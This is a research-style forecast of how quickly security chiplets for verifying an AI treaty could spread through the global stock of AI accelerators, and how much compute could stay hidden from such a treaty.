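*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Both are Epoch AI's figures for H100-equivalents, which the paper mislabels as chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) implies the same total, since it puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's. The two units can differ a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

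The 20.2 million figure also dates from about the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, so roughly 14 million of that arrived in 2025. If sales grew 2.5× in 2026, following the trend in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), they would reach 35 million. Epoch AI also estimates that NVIDIA will produce 23 million in 2026, which implies a total of about 33 million if NVIDIA has 70% of the market. Delivered chips can take weeks or months to start running in a data centre, so the forecast adds only 30 million, for a fleet of 50 million at the end of 2026.

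That may be too low. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the sites Epoch AI tracked in July had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million by the summer, though the 12 million may include sites still under construction. An error of this size would change the absolute amounts in the forecast but hardly affect the shares, because nearly all the accelerators in use in 2033 will have been sold after 2028.

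Sales in the forecast grow 2.5× in 2027, to 75 million H100-equivalents, and double in 2028, to 150 million. With 65% of the market, NVIDIA would sell about 98 million in 2028, in line with the nearly 100 million expected from it that year. After 2028, sales grow 1.5× a year in the middle case. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster growth in chip production would need dramatic economic changes. Growth of 1.5× is easier to sustain because, if new chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, each year's new accelerators would need slightly less electricity than the previous year's.

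### Three cases

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die's outline, bumps, power and interface settled | Month 4 (May 2027) | Month 10 (November 2027) | Month 10, but vendors wait |
| Die in production | Month 24 (January 2029) | Month 42 (July 2030) | Month 42 (July 2030) |
| Package freeze before shipment | 20 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| First Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators | Month 34 (late 2029) | Month 46 (late 2030) | Month 82 (late 2033) |
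| First NVIDIA generation | 2030 architecture, on time | 2030 architecture, in volume from early 2031 | 2034 architecture, in volume from early 2035 |
| First Huawei generation | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Growth in sales after 2028 | 1.75× a year | 1.5× a year | 1.3× a year |

In the fast case, states accept an existing open-source design and a die that only observes. The die is ready for accelerators that launch in late 2029. It misses NVIDIA's refresh that year because the deadline for that refresh, about February 2027, falls three months before engineers settle the details.

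The middle case depends on vendors reserving space for an unfinished die. In the slow case the engineers work at the same speed, but the vendors refuse to plan around a part that isn't in production. By July 2030 the die has just missed the design freeze for accelerators due in late 2032, and NVIDIA also declines to add it to its 2033 refresh.

Coverage could be lower than in the slow case. If a new joint design took 72 months and vendors waited for it, the first accelerators with chiplets would ship in late 2035, and NVIDIA's in late 2036. Coverage would then be close to zero for the whole period.

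### The middle case, year by year

In this forecast, NVIDIA supplies 65% of new compute, Google 20%, Amazon and AMD together 10%, and Huawei and other Chinese designers 5%. These assumed shares are close to the vendors' shares at the end of 2025. The next table gives the percentage of each vendor's new compute that has a security chiplet.

| Vendor | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
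| NVIDIA | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 5% | 50% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon and AMD | 5% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Huawei and other Chinese designers | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| All new compute | 1.5% | 48.5% | 85% | 98.5% | 100% |

These adoption rates are judgements. NVIDIA's are based on how Blackwell displaced Hopper, which happened quickly, though some older products remained. Google's adoption is slower in 2032 because its training chips may get the die a year after its cheaper ones.

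The last row weights each vendor by its share of sales. For 2031:

(65% × 50%) + (20% × 50%) + (10% × 60%) + (5% × 0%) = 48.5%

Vendors sell 506 million H100-equivalents that year, so 246 million have a chiplet. Adding the 5 million from 2030 gives 251 million. Accelerators run for five years in this forecast, so the fleet at the end of 2031 consists of everything sold from 2027 to 2031:

75 + 150 + 225 + 338 + 506 = 1,294 million

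The coverage share is 251 / 1,294, or 19%. The other years work the same way, with all amounts in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | New compute | New, with chiplet | Fleet | Fleet with chiplet | Fleet without | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 225 | 0 | 494 | 0 | 494 | 0% |
| 2030 | 338 | 5 | 818 | 5 | 812 | 1% |
| 2031 | 506 | 246 | 1,294 | 251 | 1,043 | 19% |
| 2032 | 759 | 645 | 1,978 | 896 | 1,082 | 45% |
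| 2033 | 1,139 | 1,122 | 2,967 | 2,018 | 949 | 68% |
| 2034 | 1,709 | 1,709 | 4,451 | 3,727 | 724 | 84% |
| 2035 | 2,563 | 2,563 | 6,676 | 6,284 | 392 | 94% |
| 2036 | 3,844 | 3,844 | 10,014 | 9,883 | 131 | 99% |

A fleet of 10 billion H100-equivalents in 2036 would be 200 times as large as today's. That number deserves little weight, but the forecast shares are more reliable. Compute without a chiplet peaks in 2032, two years after the first chiplet ships, at more than 20 times the entire 2026 fleet.

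The fast case applies these adoption rates a year earlier, except that NVIDIA's are 10% in 2030, 80% in 2031 and 100% from 2032. The slow case applies them three years later, or four years later for NVIDIA.

| End of year | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| 2031 | 42% | 19% | 0% |
| 2032 | 69% | 45% | 0% |
| 2033 | 85% | 68% | Under 1% |
| 2034 | 94% | 84% | 5% |
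| 2035 | 99% | 94% | 23% |
| 2036 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 47% |

The fast case is only about a year ahead of the middle one because NVIDIA's 2030 architecture is the first to include the chiplet in both, and political urgency can no longer get one into Feynman. The slow case is more than three years behind the middle one.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay at their middle-case values. It ranks the inputs by how much they change coverage at the end of 2033, which is 68% in the middle case.

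| Input | Middle case | Changed to | End of 2033 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors reserve space for an unfinished die | Yes | No | 1% | 53% |
| Time to a production-ready die | 42 months | 72 months | 1% | 53% |
| | | 24 months | 74% | 99% |
| Decision date | January 2027 | January 2028 | 27% | 88% |
| First NVIDIA generation | 2030 architecture | 2032 architecture | 35% | 89% |
| Growth in sales after 2028 | 1.5× a year | 1.3× a year | 61% | 98% |
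| | | 2.5× a year | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| Service life | 5 years | 6 years | 65% | 96% |
| | | 3 years | 84% | 100% |
| Google fits the die | Yes | Never | 54% | 79% |
| Huawei and other Chinese designers fit it | Yes | Never | 66% | 94% |

The first two inputs have the same effect because both make the die arrive too late for anything that launches before late 2033. An earlier die would raise the verifiable share much less than a later one would lower it, because NVIDIA's date would not move even if Google, Amazon and AMD could launch a year earlier.

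The forecast changes in steps as the decision date moves later. The middle case leaves five months before NVIDIA's freeze, so a decision in May 2027 would give almost the same result as one in January, but a decision in the autumn could cause a two-year delay at NVIDIA.

Fleet growth ranks only fifth among the factors affecting coverage, though it matters a great deal once every new accelerator has a chiplet. Varying it from 1.3× to 2.5× changes coverage less than whether NVIDIA meets one particular freeze deadline.

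By 2036 the order of these effects is different. A one-year delay still lowers the verifiable share by 11 points, but Google's refusal lowers it by 20, and that loss would be permanent. Huawei's refusal lowers the share only slightly at either date, though it could still make the United States unwilling to support the treaty.

### From technical coverage to treaty coverage

A chiplet helps a treaty only if the accelerator's owner is subject to that treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared capacity. Chiplets address the first problem and help with the second. Koopmanschap and Barten think the third is the most likely to defeat a treaty, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

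So the technical share has to come down by three deductions.

The treaty would not cover accelerators in states that stay outside it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% elsewhere. If the United States, China and countries with close to half of the remaining compute joined, about 10% would be outside the treaty. If China stayed out as well, about 20% would be.

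Some accelerators inside member states will go undeclared, and ownership data allow a rough estimate of how many. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could not assign to a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace much of this too, leaving on the order of a million untraced, or 5% of the total for all owners, named and unnamed.

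The estimate has two weaknesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sales figures, company disclosures and analysts' estimates to assign chips to owners, which does not show where the chips are, and its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk, which counts smuggled chips and foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent, estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Even the low end is well above 1.12 million. Rented accelerators are less of a worry than smuggled ones because those in member states would carry chiplets like any others there.

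The last deduction is for declared accelerators at sites that inspectors can't visit or don't know about. A chiplet at such a site might still report, but nobody could check it for tampering. The forecast takes off another 5% as a guess. Outsiders have become much better at finding sites. Koopmanschap and Barten give Epoch AI's coverage as 15% of the 20.2 million, but that share comes from an older total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 2.5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 15 million in late 2025. By September 2026 Epoch AI had mapped sites with 44% of the world's compute, without a treaty requiring owners to help.

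Together the deductions leave 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81%, of the technical share.

| End of year | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9% | Under 1% | 0% |
| 2031 | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| 2032 | 56% | 37% | 0% |
| 2033 | 69% | 55% | Under 1% |
| 2034 | 76% | 68% | 4% |
| 2035 | 80% | 76% | 19% |
| 2036 | 81% | 80% | 38% |

This method assumes that the missing accelerators are as likely to have chiplets as the rest. Cheaters would rather hide old accelerators without chiplets, so the true share could be a little higher.

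Treaty coverage in this forecast can't exceed 81%, however good the chiplets are. In the middle case, the treaty's share rises from 55% in 2033 to 80% in 2036, but the compute it can't verify still grows from 1.3 billion to 2.0 billion H100-equivalents, because a fixed fraction of a growing fleet stays outside its coverage. After about 2034, adding another signatory or improving the registry would increase coverage more than faster chiplet adoption would.

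### What the remainder could train

The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate. If training achieves 40% of that 16-bit rate, one H100 would do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days.

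Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million H100-equivalents to be unaccounted for in the 2025 data, which is enough for six such runs at once. If the same 5% is missing from the 2026 fleet, it is enough for 15. In the middle case, accelerators without chiplets make up only 1.3% of the fleet by the end of 2036, but they could carry out 800 of these runs at once. They have about 75 times the computing power that OpenAI used for research, training and serving its customers in December 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

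Frontier runs in 2036 will presumably be far larger, so a secret project with 1.3% of the world's compute might not take the lead, but it could still break a fixed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with strict training limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each limit.

| Training run | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Time with 10,000 hidden | Time with 100,000 hidden |
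|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 325 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,250 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | 325,000 | 8 years | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state did try. The first finding depends on one study of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Equipment totalling 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container.

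The sizes given for hidden sites are based on the H100's efficiency, with 10,000 H100s drawing about 10 megawatts. If work per watt improves 1.6× a year, a 10-megawatt site full of accelerators made in 2030 would hold about 430,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in under 90 days. In the middle case, nearly all accelerators made that year lack chiplets. Hidden sites with a given amount of compute will therefore get harder to find when the stock of accelerators without chiplets is largest.

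Retirement doesn't solve this either. The forecast removes accelerators from the fleet after five years, but an owner who meant to cheat could keep old ones and claim to have scrapped them. In the middle case, vendors sell a total of 1.2 billion H100-equivalents without chiplets. Keeping one in a thousand of these would be enough for seven training runs the size of Grok 4's.

So a high coverage share can't show that nobody has broken a limit on training. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. That would work for accelerators that leave the factory after the treaty starts, but not for those already sold.

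### How the result compares with published estimates

Published lead times look shorter than the middle case mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Years | Middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Technical work by leading chip firms | 1.5–4 | Die in production after 3.5 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Building security into new AI chips | 3–5 | First accelerators after 3.8 years |
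| Petrie and Aarne | Changing leading designs, then displacing old hardware in frontier development | 3.7–7.9 | Coverage of 0% to 83% over that span |
| CNAS's development time plus deployment, as Ansari cites it | Development, then sufficiently wide deployment | 5.5–8 | Coverage of about 32% to 84% over that span |
| Forecasting AI Futures | Developing fully tamper-proof hardware, then replacing chips at major data centres | 6–12 from early 2026 | Coverage of 45% at the end of 2032, nearly 100% by 2037 |

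CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that leading firms could build the necessary hardware security in as little as 18 months of "involved technical effort", or that it could take up to four years. The estimate is based on the view that chips sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have much of what is needed and mainly lack protection against tampering, which a vendor would add to its own security features. It excludes the time rival states would need to agree on a separate die and the wait for the next package freeze. The middle case's 42 months, including six to agree requirements, can therefore fall within the CNAS range even though the first accelerator ships later.

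Ansari's account of the full CNAS report includes the further four years for deployment. The middle case is consistent with that estimate, since its coverage reaches 84% at the end of 2034, about four years after the first accelerators with chiplets.

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of three to five years is the hardest to compare because it may or may not include replacing the old fleet. If it doesn't, it matches the middle case for when new chips could have the security built in. If it does, it is much more optimistic, since the middle case has only 19% coverage five years after the decision. Scher and Thiergart also assume far more political will, which might lead vendors to take shortcuts that the middle case doesn't assume.

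*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog post, estimates that wide deployment of fully tamper-proof hardware would be feasible in about 2032 to 2037. Retrofitted hardware that reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it could come in 2029 to 2033. The middle case here reaches 50% early in 2033 and 90% in 2035, both within the first range. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the blog post takes its development times from the CNAS report.

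The same post calls its dates feasible rather than likely. It gives about a 15% chance that the United States and China sign an AI treaty involving hardware mechanisms by 2030, and 30% if hardware that shows tampering is available by 2029. It describes these numbers as intuitive guesses. If they are roughly right, the decision in this forecast would most likely come well after January 2027, and the sensitivity table shows how much even a one-year delay would reduce the share of compute a treaty could verify.

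### Whether chip manufacturing will stay concentrated long enough

The forecast assumes that a few companies will still make nearly all accelerators in the 2030s, but Ansari argues that this may not last. Hardware controls are practical now because states need to deal with only a few designers and factories. Ansari expects this opportunity to narrow over roughly the time needed to develop and deploy the mechanisms, 5.5 to 8 years. Counted from January 2027, that period would end between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, when the middle case has chiplets spreading through the fleet.

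Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried. They point out that TSMC has no rival at comparable scale in the packaging that frontier accelerators use, that three firms make the HBM, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They don't expect this to change in the coming years, and they think a secret factory could not make frontier chips today.

The evidence so far favours them on volume. Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's AI compute had fallen over time, to just over 5% at the end of 2025. One of China's largest data centres, built by Huawei with Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But chiplets need concentration to last well into the 2030s, and Chinese memory makers are only now starting to produce HBM in quantity. Ansari is concerned about those later years, which today's market shares do little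 to predict.

If factories outside the treaty made 20% of new compute from 2033 onward, all of it without chiplets, technical coverage at the end of 2036 would be 80% instead of 99%. It would stay near 80% for as long as those factories kept their share. A treaty signed while TSMC still packages almost all accelerators could require chiplets in every one by dealing with that company alone. One signed in 2034 might have to bring in several more packaging companies, some of them in countries that don't want to join.
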